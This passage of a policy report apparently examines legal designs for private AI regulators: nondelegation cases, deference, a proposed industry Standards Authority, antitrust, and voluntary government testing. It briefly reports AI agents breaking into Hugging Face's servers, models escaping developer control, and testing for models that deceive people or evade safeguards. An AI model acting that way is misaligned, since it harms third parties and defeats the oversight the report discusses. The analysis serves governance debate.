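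Suppose the Authority suspends a trainer for 60 days for doping a horse. The suspension begins at once unless an administrative law judge or the FTC postpones it. The trainer can ask the judge, and then perhaps the FTC, to overturn the decision, but by then he may have served the 60 days and lost his clients. The Fifth Circuit thought this review came too late to make the Authority subordinate to the FTC. The Congressional Research Service reports that the court also objected that the Authority could open investigations, impose fines and sue people in federal court without the FTC's permission. Someone facing these actions might settle even if the case against them is weak, just to end it.

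The Sixth Circuit gave more weight to the FTC's powers. The FTC can review sanctions, and the court thought the agency could also adopt a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before bringing a case. The challengers also lost because they attacked the act as a whole, which meant they had to show that it could never operate validly. A trainer whose suspension was badly handled might still win a narrower case in the Sixth Circuit.

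The Fifth Circuit's account of how an investigation affects its target is more realistic than the Sixth Circuit's. *Consumers' Research* also gives the Fifth Circuit some support, because the FCC had to approve the private company's figures, however casually, while nobody at the FTC has to approve the Authority's charges. The Sixth Circuit's best point is that the FTC could tighten its control at any time, and a judge should perhaps wait to see whether it does before striking down an act of Congress. The federal government has asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, and a party to the Sixth Circuit case has also sought review. The petitions were pending on September 8, 2026.

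### Expelling a firm before the SEC has looked

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning could threaten FINRA, whose staff also bring charges without asking a federal agency. FINRA's defenders can reply that the SEC has stronger powers than the FTC. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself when the public interest requires it, and can suspend or revoke FINRA's registration for serious failures.

The D.C. Circuit found a narrower problem in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024). A FINRA panel had decided to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage firm, and ordered it to stop certain practices. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, FINRA's staff accused it of ignoring the order and started an expedited proceeding to expel it. The court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member this way before the SEC had reviewed the merits, because the firm might not survive long enough to benefit from a later review.

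This ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional. FINRA could continue the proceeding as long as the SEC could review an expulsion before it took effect. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

Closer supervision by the SEC would not satisfy critics who object to how FINRA's leaders are chosen. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has argued in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires people who hold continuing positions with significant federal authority to be appointed by the President, usually with the Senate's consent, or in some cases by a court or the head of a department. FINRA's leaders are not appointed this way. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the horse racing Authority because it considered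 the Authority private. The Cato Institute objects that this reasoning would let the government escape constitutional limits by giving its powers to a corporation.

Congress could avoid this argument by having government officials appoint the private regulator's leaders, as the SEC does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors. A body under enough government control may count as part of the government, as the Supreme Court decided in the case of Amtrak, the passenger railway. The private nondelegation doctrine would then no longer apply, but the body would also be somewhat less independent of politicians.

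### Who decides what a rule means

Suppose Congress created an AI regulator similar to FINRA, and the regulator told developers that "release" includes use of a model by their own staff. A developer that disagreed could eventually challenge that reading in federal court, where the weight given to the regulator's reading would depend on three Supreme Court decisions about deference to agencies.

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned a clean air law that regulated every "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole factory as one source, so an owner could add a polluting machine by cutting pollution elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this reading with a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable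 reading by the agency in charge of it.

In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran disputed how the Department of Veterans Affairs read the word "relevant" in its own regulation. Courts had long deferred to agencies' readings of their own regulations under a separate rule. The Supreme Court kept that rule but narrowed it. A judge may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the judge has applied all the ordinary methods of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment rather than a justification its lawyers came up with during the lawsuit.

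*Loper Bright* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, so judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They can still learn from an agency's experience, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency, for instance by letting it define a term. The decision left *Kisor* in place.

Under all three decisions, a private regulator is in a weaker position than an agency. When a broker appeals, the court reviews the SEC's decision, so before 2024 any deference on the meaning of the securities laws went to the SEC. Appeals courts have also deferred to the SEC's readings of rules that private regulators wrote and the SEC approved. It is unclear how *Kisor* applies to these rules. FINRA's staff can't state the SEC's official position, but the SEC can adopt their reading as its own.

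The AI regulator's chances would therefore depend on where the word "release" appeared. If Congress had used it in the statute without letting anyone define it, the court would decide what it meant, and the regulator could only try to persuade the judges. If the word appeared in the regulator's own rule, the court might defer somewhat to the supervising agency's reading. If it appeared only in the developer's safety framework, neither *Chevron* nor *Kisor* would ever have required a judge to defer, because a company's document is neither a statute nor a regulation. The regulator would do best to write "release includes internal use" into a rule and have the agency approve it before a dispute began, so that there would be no ambiguity to argue about.

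Few disputes would get that far, though. Most firms that FINRA charges settle, and an AI developer in a hurry to sell its model would have similar reasons to accept a reading it thought was wrong. A private regulator can therefore have a lot of power in practice to decide what rules mean, even though courts owe it no deference.

### Which powers an AI regulator could hold

A private AI regulator's legal position would vary with how much it could force on an unwilling developer.

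| Power | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish tests and voluntary guidance | Safe | It compels nobody |
| Draft binding safety standards | Probably safe if an agency must approve them | *Adkins* and *Consumers' Research* |
| Demand records and bring charges | Doubtful without an agency's permission | The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree |
| Fine a developer | Doubtful if the fine takes effect before an agency can review it | The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree |
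| Block a release or expel a developer | Very doubtful unless an agency reviews the decision first | *Alpine* |

The Cato Institute suggests a similar division of work. Private bodies would research, test, audit and set standards. Decisions that compel disclosure, punish a developer or stop it from deploying a model would either be made by a federal agency or take effect only after prompt, independent agency review.

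Anthropic's draft federal bill keeps the most coercive power with the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review developers regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Only the department could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. That should avoid most nondelegation problems, but the department could use this power only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Agents that broke into another company's servers and read its files might not meet that test.

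### Whether a supervised regulator can be fast

People who want a private AI regulator usually want one because agencies are slow. The Cato Institute points out that the supervision the Constitution requires brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the private body was supposed to avoid. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a proposed FINRA rule and can extend that to about eight months. At the pace of releases that Kalkar and colleagues cite, a new testing standard could be several models out of date by the time it took effect.

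One reply is that the Constitution requires an agency's approval but does not require a long review. Under *Consumers' Research*, an official could approve a routine change to a hacking test in an afternoon. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because an agency that approves everything that quickly isn't checking much. Quick approval may be good enough for a change to a test but a poor way to decide how much risk the public should accept.

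The Cato Institute also proposes stricter procedures for decisions with higher stakes. Experts could update technical standards continuously, and a developer with a minor fault could keep a provisional certificate while fixing it. A decision to block a model would get the fullest review, with deadlines for the agency, a designated court, and a rule on whether the developer could deploy the model under temporary safeguards during an appeal.

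Emergencies are a harder problem. Requiring the SEC to review an expulsion before it takes effect makes sense for a brokerage, although customers may lose money in the meantime. An AI model that has escaped its test environment could do its damage over a weekend. The supervising agency could have the power to order a short pause itself, on advice from the private regulator's staff. But the agency would then need people available at any hour who understood that advice, and a shortage of such people is one of the main reasons for wanting a private regulator.

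To ease that shortage, the Cato Institute proposes several small private regulators, each overseen by an agency that already knows the field. One for cybersecurity would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models are covered and set a minimum standard for testing. This would suit a single-purpose model, but a general-purpose model can write malware and explain virology, so its developer would answer to several regulators, which might disagree about what counts as a release. Cato also warns that developers might try to be placed under the most lenient regulator.

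### The Long-Term Stock Exchange's AI rules

A stock exchange is also an SRO, and it can bind the companies listed on it. On December 1, 2026, the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), a small US exchange for companies that want to emphasise long-term goals, announced that it had filed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

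LTSE has used this route before. In 2019 it proposed a rule requiring its listed companies to develop and publish certain long-term policies (SEC, *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425*, 2019). LTSE presented the rule in the Federal Register (2019) as a choice for companies and investors who preferred such standards. The SEC approved the long-term principles, according to LTSE's *Listing Standards*.

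The AI standards would also be voluntary, because a listing rule binds only companies that list on the exchange. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic debuted on Nasdaq in November. LTSE could bind Anthropic only if the company also listed there, and it couldn't bind a developer whose shares don't trade publicly.

A second listing would be easy to give up. The Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a dual-listed company's shares can trade on every US exchange. If LTSE delisted Anthropic over a bad safety report, Anthropic's shares would keep trading on Nasdaq. Losing the voluntary LTSE listing might embarrass the company in front of investors who had bought the shares partly because of it.

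Once the SEC approves a listing rule, the exchange has a legal duty to enforce it, so approval would require LTSE to decide whether a company's examination was independent enough and its report complete. A company that LTSE delisted could ask the SEC to review the decision and then go to court, much as Saad did. For the first time, an AI safety promise would be a condition of listing on a US exchange, and another exchange could copy the wording. Approval would mean only that the SEC considered the rule consistent with the securities laws, not that it considered the safeguards adequate.

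Even that is open to challenge. In December 2024 the full Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight to throw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq rules that required listed companies to disclose the diversity of their boards or explain why they lacked diverse directors. The majority held that a rule does not serve the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act, which include preventing fraud and manipulation, merely because it makes companies disclose more information. LTSE has a better argument than Nasdaq had, because a serious AI accident could wipe out much of a developer's share price, which gives investors a reason to want to know how well the company guards against one. But an opponent could argue that the standards are really meant to protect the public from AI and that investor protection is a pretext.

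The SEC probably couldn't extend the standards to Nasdaq by itself. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit struck down an SEC rule that imposed one policy on shareholder voting rights across the exchanges, because Congress had not given the SEC that much power over how companies govern themselves. Congress can grant such power, as it did in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when it told the SEC to make every exchange require independent audit committees. A similar instruction about AI safety would apply to Anthropic without its consent.

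## The plan for an industry-run Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Congress has given the SEC no such instruction about AI safety, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private regulator that wouldn't need one. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies wanted to launch a standards body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea had started in July as a federally supervised body that could eventually have kept a model off the US market.

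### The July proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Federal officials would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of its funding, because testing frontier models takes scarce staff and a lot of computing power.

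The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it let people download the model. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each new model with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would test the model for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later build secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a developer could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if the model passed them.

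In that compulsory version, the body would decide which developers the rules covered, what the tests were and who had passed. Hassabis doesn't describe any way to appeal its decisions. Only a law could impose such a requirement, and US courts would probably want a federal agency to review any decision to block a model before that decision took effect.

The voluntary version would have developers hand over models "up to 30 days" before launch. That is a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model the day before launch and still comply. Fortune (2026) gave the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a stricter rule. The body would also review only models that developers decide to release. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of the agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model, which the body wouldn't have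 seen until OpenAI decided to release it.

Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described the signals from the Trump administration as "very positive".

### Why the federal version stalled

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also backed a regulator like FINRA, which the SEC supervises. If the SEC supervised the AI regulator too, SEC staff could more easily judge whether it had treated a developer fairly than whether its tests were good, because they know securities better than they know subjects like virology.

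According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, White House officials drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the work stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. These explanations may both be right, but they don't confirm each other because they come from the same unnamed sources. Even if signed, an order would have fallen short of Hassabis's second stage, because a president generally can't make companies join a private regulator without authority from Congress.

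The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved. This made it easy for opponents to block the plan by withholding their agreement. The leaders of Meta and Nvidia had just objected, and there could hardly be a consensus without those two companies, since Meta develops frontier models and Nvidia sells the chips that train them.

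Some opponents reject the plan's premise. Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but questions who gets to write the rules. He accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a related argument against a later Anthropic plan, which he called "regulatory capture". In Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he says that companies building many small custom models can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance as big laboratories can.

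Hassabis's exemption for weaker models addresses much of Sacks's point but less of Gomez's, because a body funded by the leading developers would set the threshold between exempt and covered models and change it as the technology improved. A threshold set slightly too low could delay each of a small rival's releases by a month.

### What SAFA would do

OpenAI said publicly on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Almost all the more specific details come from unnamed sources. The companies did not immediately respond to questions for Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

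| | Hassabis's public proposal | SAFA, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Test frontier models before release and set best practices | Support outside testers, set guidelines for incident reports, define how voluntary commitments work in practice, and set qualifications for auditors |
| Own testing | Yes | Undecided |
| Membership | Any developer whose model crosses the threshold | Undecided, with Meta and many open-source developers expected to be outside the first round of assessments |
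| Funding | Mostly from industry | No known formula |
| Federal supervision | Yes | None at first, though some company representatives hope for a later relationship |
| Start | Ideally before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

As of early December 2026, SAFA's launch is unconfirmed. Some news aggregators describe it as already running, but no announcement by any of the three companies supports this.

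The item on voluntary commitments matters most for interpretive authority. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether a clause in OpenAI's framework depended on long-range autonomy, no outside body had published an interpretation of it. SAFA could publish one for every developer with similar wording before the next model came out. It could also choose the interpretation that suited its founders, which might make it harder for outsiders to argue for a stricter one.

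That makes the choice of people important. For chief executive, the working group has considered Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano has the expertise, but he would be advising a body that judges OpenAI while helping to govern its foundation. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its lists, according to 李's summary.

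### How a private body could bind a developer

No law requires anyone to follow SAFA, and as Stan notes, nobody has set out its enforcement powers. It could still gain some by contract.

Suppose each member signs an agreement to follow SAFA's standards and accept its interpretation of them. SAFA decides that "release" includes a developer's own staff using a model, and one member disagrees. The agreement could send the dispute to an arbitrator and make the loser pay, say, $50 million. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court would normally enforce the award even if the judge would have interpreted the word differently. The judge could set it aside only for serious faults, such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. In this respect, a private contract could make an outside body's interpretation of a rule more final than a federal agency's interpretation of a statute,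 which judges no longer have to accept.

But the founders would have to write a contract that binds themselves, and they could later agree to amend it. A member that expected a ruling against it could also resign. The agreement could require a year's notice, which would cover about six releases at the pace Kalkar and colleagues cite, and could let SAFA keep a deposit. Developers would have to accept these terms before knowing which rulings they would dislike, and a developer that never signed would have no obligations to SAFA.

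A public promise to follow SAFA's standards could have legal force without a penalty clause. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes how the agency could base such cases on published safety commitments. But the FTC would have to choose to bring a case, and a company could leave SAFA and delete the promise from its website. It would then be answerable only for what it had done while the promise was up.

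SAFA could put pressure on non-members by buying access to their models, running the same tests that members face, and publishing any failures. Readers might take these findings more seriously than a complaint from an advocacy group. But a developer that refused to cooperate could withhold its unreleased models, and could truthfully say that its rivals had paid for the report.

Customers and insurers might give developers a financial reason to act on such findings. A bank could refuse to buy from a developer without SAFA's approval, an insurer could charge that developer more, and a government department could write the standards into its purchasing rules. Contracts that require SAFA's standards might still bind a developer after it leaves SAFA. If it had promised a bank that it would follow the standards for three years, resigning wouldn't release it from that promise.

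Industry-run standards can become binding, as they have for payment cards. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council to maintain security rules for businesses that handle card data. A shop that ignores the rules risks penalties under its contract with its bank and may lose the ability to take cards. The rules bind because the card companies control access to card payments, which almost every shop needs.

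SAFA's members have no comparable power over Meta. A bank that wants the most capable model, or the cheapest, can drop its demand for a certificate, and someone who downloads an open model may have no purchasing contract in which to demand one. The US government is a large enough buyer to change developers' behaviour, but its president has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes". Google could perhaps gain power closer to that of the card companies by refusing to rent computing power to developers that reject SAFA's rules, but that would raise antitrust problems.

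### Antitrust law and joint slowdowns

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. It affects SAFA because its members would be agreeing on how to make and release competing products. An agreement on how to test models for hacking skills is fairly easy to defend, since customers get better information and each company still decides when to launch. An agreement not to launch before March is much harder to defend. Holland & Knight warn that a joint slowdown could look like competitors restricting output or slowing innovation.

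Arguing that competition is dangerous may not help the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and a private group couldn't excuse itself by arguing that competition was bad for the public. The case for AI companies slowing down together rests on a similar claim, that racing is dangerous. Their claim may be stronger than the engineers' was, but they would have to make it to Congress.

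SAFA could even be sued for interpreting its own rules. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the society had a safety code for boilers, and Hydrolevel was a small company that sold a device for shutting off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. An executive of the market leader sat on the society's committee for that part of the code. He helped arrange an enquiry to the society and shape its answer, which implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. His company's salespeople used the answer to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing from the scheme. If SAFA's committee on the meaning of "release" included staff from Google and OpenAI, a competitor that lost business because of the committee's interpretation would cite this case.

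Supervision by a federal agency might have given the companies more protection from antitrust suits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let brokers fix their commissions despite the antitrust laws, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. A regulator that Congress placed under an agency could make a similar argument. Hassabis's proposal allows the standards body to coordinate a slowdown if things become serious enough. Without federal supervision, that would be the riskiest function for SAFA to keep.

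The companies disagree somewhat about how much this matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company could work on safety without waiting for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman is right about anything OpenAI does alone, since a company can slow down without an agreement. But Amodei has reason to worry about collective action. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* mentions a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the pace of improvement.

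Federal officials don't sound keen on an antitrust waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying that regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. His department can review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue, but a private plaintiff could still sue for three times its losses. A 2014 federal statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Congress has eased antitrust law for joint research and standards-writing organisations, though Holland & Knight call the existing protections only partial.

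SAFA can probably write tests, incident forms and qualifications for auditors if it lets outsiders take part and keeps members' commercial plans out of its discussions. It would need help from Congress to impose a common limit on how fast members develop AI.

### Amodei's federal agency and ARI's public standards

Amodei prefers to give the final decision to the government. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk were unacceptable.

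Amodei had earlier supported only transparency laws because he thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real risks and created pointless paperwork. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he and Hassabis disagree over whether the government should be the sole final referee. Hassabis would begin with volunteers, while Amodei wants the power to block models in place from the first day.

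The strongest reason for Amodei's approach is that it covers companies that would refuse to join SAFA. He made this argument in a September essay, which The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes and attacks. In a second essay on November 30, he asked Congress to consider mandatory audits and the power to block training as well as release. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. That rule would cover some internal use, which Hassabis's review before release would miss. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's view that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Anthropic is still helping to plan SAFA, which makes sense if SAFA is a stopgap.

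Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it, but under the draft bill the government would have to persuade a judge to stop a release.

A government with the power to stop models might also abuse it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that President Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board in November before it reinstated Huang as chief executive. An official who could delay a product worth billions of dollars would have more bargaining power than one who could only lobby. Amodei wants safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The judge in Anthropic's draft bill is one such safeguard, and the process is slow partly by design.

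Haykel and Kimball, of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), want the government to write the standards because developers keep retreating from their own. SAFA would mostly leave that problem unsolved. Its rules would be harder to change than a single company's framework, since a developer would need the others' agreement, but all three founders might want the same change at the same time. ARI's approach would need officials who could tell when developers' advice was self-serving, and some members of SAFA's working group already think the Commerce Department's testing centre has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

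### Whether SAFA would delay a law or help to write one

One prediction is that politicians will treat SAFA as a reason to do nothing. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) describe how technology companies facing calls to ban police use of facial recognition began to support regulation instead. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional and did not ban police use. Their example is a weak law, but a private body could serve the same purpose. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a similar complaint about SAFA. According to 李's summary, the complaint was that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another institution.

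The White House's demand for consensus fits this prediction, since it made government action wait for agreement within the industry. But SAFA can hardly have caused the delay so far, because its existence is unconfirmed. Trump opposed new restrictions before The Information reported the plan, and Congress was already moving slowly.

The main House bill has also become stricter since September. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a version that would let more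 protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues add that her version would require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not signed on.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says AI legislation will still be hard to pass. Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto. Trump is a much bigger obstacle to legislation than a standards body could be, though SAFA would give wavering legislators a reason not to support a bill.

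The opposite prediction is that lawmakers will use SAFA's standards as a starting point for the law. California did something similar with SB 53, which made the safety frameworks that AI companies had published voluntarily enforceable. SAFA's reported subjects overlap heavily with those of the FRONTIER Act, and a congressional aide who needs a definition of a qualified auditor would probably look at an existing one before writing a new one.

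A 1995 federal law also requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. Under government guidance, that term covers only standards developed through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. Standards that three companies wrote in private wouldn't qualify. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want agencies to adopt SAFA's work, they will have to share control with rivals and critics, which would also help them in an antitrust case.

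Both predictions could come true if SAFA holds off a law for a year or two and then supplies its wording. SAFA supplying the wording seems more likely to me than SAFA itself causing a long delay, but it could still be worrying. Suppose SAFA defines "release" as sale to the public and Congress copies the definition. Trahan's outline would still let California pass a wider definition that covered internal use, but the July bill might not.

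## US government testing and the White House accord: voluntary practice under pressure

No federal law requires a frontier developer to let the US government test a model before release. But developers have been giving officials early access to models since 2024, and in September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising audits and board oversight. These arrangements are voluntary, but they could become binding if refusing became too damaging for the companies or if Congress wrote them into law.

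### How a practice becomes an obligation

Suppose that every leading developer sends its new models to a government laboratory for testing. After a few years people expect this, and a developer that skips the test has to explain why. Others then begin to rely on the test. An agency might plan its cyber defences on the assumption that it will see each model a month early, and an insurer might ask for the test report before setting a premium. A developer that refuses the test now risks higher premiums or the loss of government contracts. Eventually a legislature may make the test compulsory, probably in much the same form.

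The last step is not automatic. Since 1992 the FDA has invited companies to consult it before they sell food from a new genetically modified crop, and companies have routinely done so. In 2001 the agency proposed making advance notice compulsory, but it never finished the rule. Companies kept consulting the FDA anyway, partly because it could already act against unsafe food and they wanted to hear its objections early.

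How people describe a practice also affects whether it becomes binding. In international law, a custom binds states only if they follow it because they think the law requires it. American courts don't apply that test to AI developers, but something similar happens in politics. If a company calls every test voluntary, it can still use that as a reason to skip the next one.

### Testing by agreement

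The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and had it continue testing models.

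That September, OpenAI said CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of that computer and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Voluntary testing works well in a case like this, because the developer wanted a secure product and the repair was quick. A finding that should delay a launch by three months would be a harder test of the arrangement, since CAISI could only advise the company to wait.

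The administration's interest in such testing grew in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. For months before that, officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order establishing federal agency reviews of frontier models, which ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes as voluntary. The order made the practice more official, but a later president could revoke it unilaterally.

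The same week, OpenAI went further than the order by publishing a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. The blueprint lists developers' existing partnerships with CAISI among the "building blocks" of such a law, so OpenAI was proposing to make its own voluntary practice mandatory for all frontier developers. The requirement would be less of a burden for OpenAI than for a rival that had never let officials test its models.

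But developers would only have to take the test, not pass it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading of the blueprint, points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had enough staff to test only two models in the time allowed and three arrived, the third developer could release its model untested without breaking any rule. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

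Khan also worries that Congress would be codifying practices that don't fit together. The White House commitments, the EU's Code of Practice and the state laws use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to work out methods later with the companies it would be measuring. Khan mentions a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report four years after Congress passed it.

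### Whether release now needs approval

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, officials already have much of the power that Congress is still debating.

The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline are the best evidence for this. US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain technology goes to a foreign country or, in some cases, to a foreign national inside the United States. A developer can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals, so a licence requirement might lead it to withdraw a model from everyone. This power doesn't depend on the developer's consent, but it interrupts a particular product and doesn't oblige every developer to ask permission before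 launching. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5.

The rest of the evidence suggests that developers faced pressure, but no general rule requiring government approval. The June reviews are voluntary. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were debating whether the government should have to involve a federal court to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). That debate suggests officials could not already refuse permission. Trump said that week that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools, but he was arguing against new rules, and he didn't claim that developers needed his approval.

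A developer that saw what happened to Fable 5 would still be wise to find out informally whether officials object to its next model. To an outsider, this would look a lot like an approval system. The difference would be visible only if officials objected and the developer launched anyway, and no such case appears to be public. Refusing has clearly become riskier, but the consequences are uncertain and depend on how much officials dislike a particular model. Under an approval system, a developer would at least know what it had to show and how to appeal.

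### What the companies promised in the accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to get into other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board oversees these three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

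The accord creates no new regulatory requirement or penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

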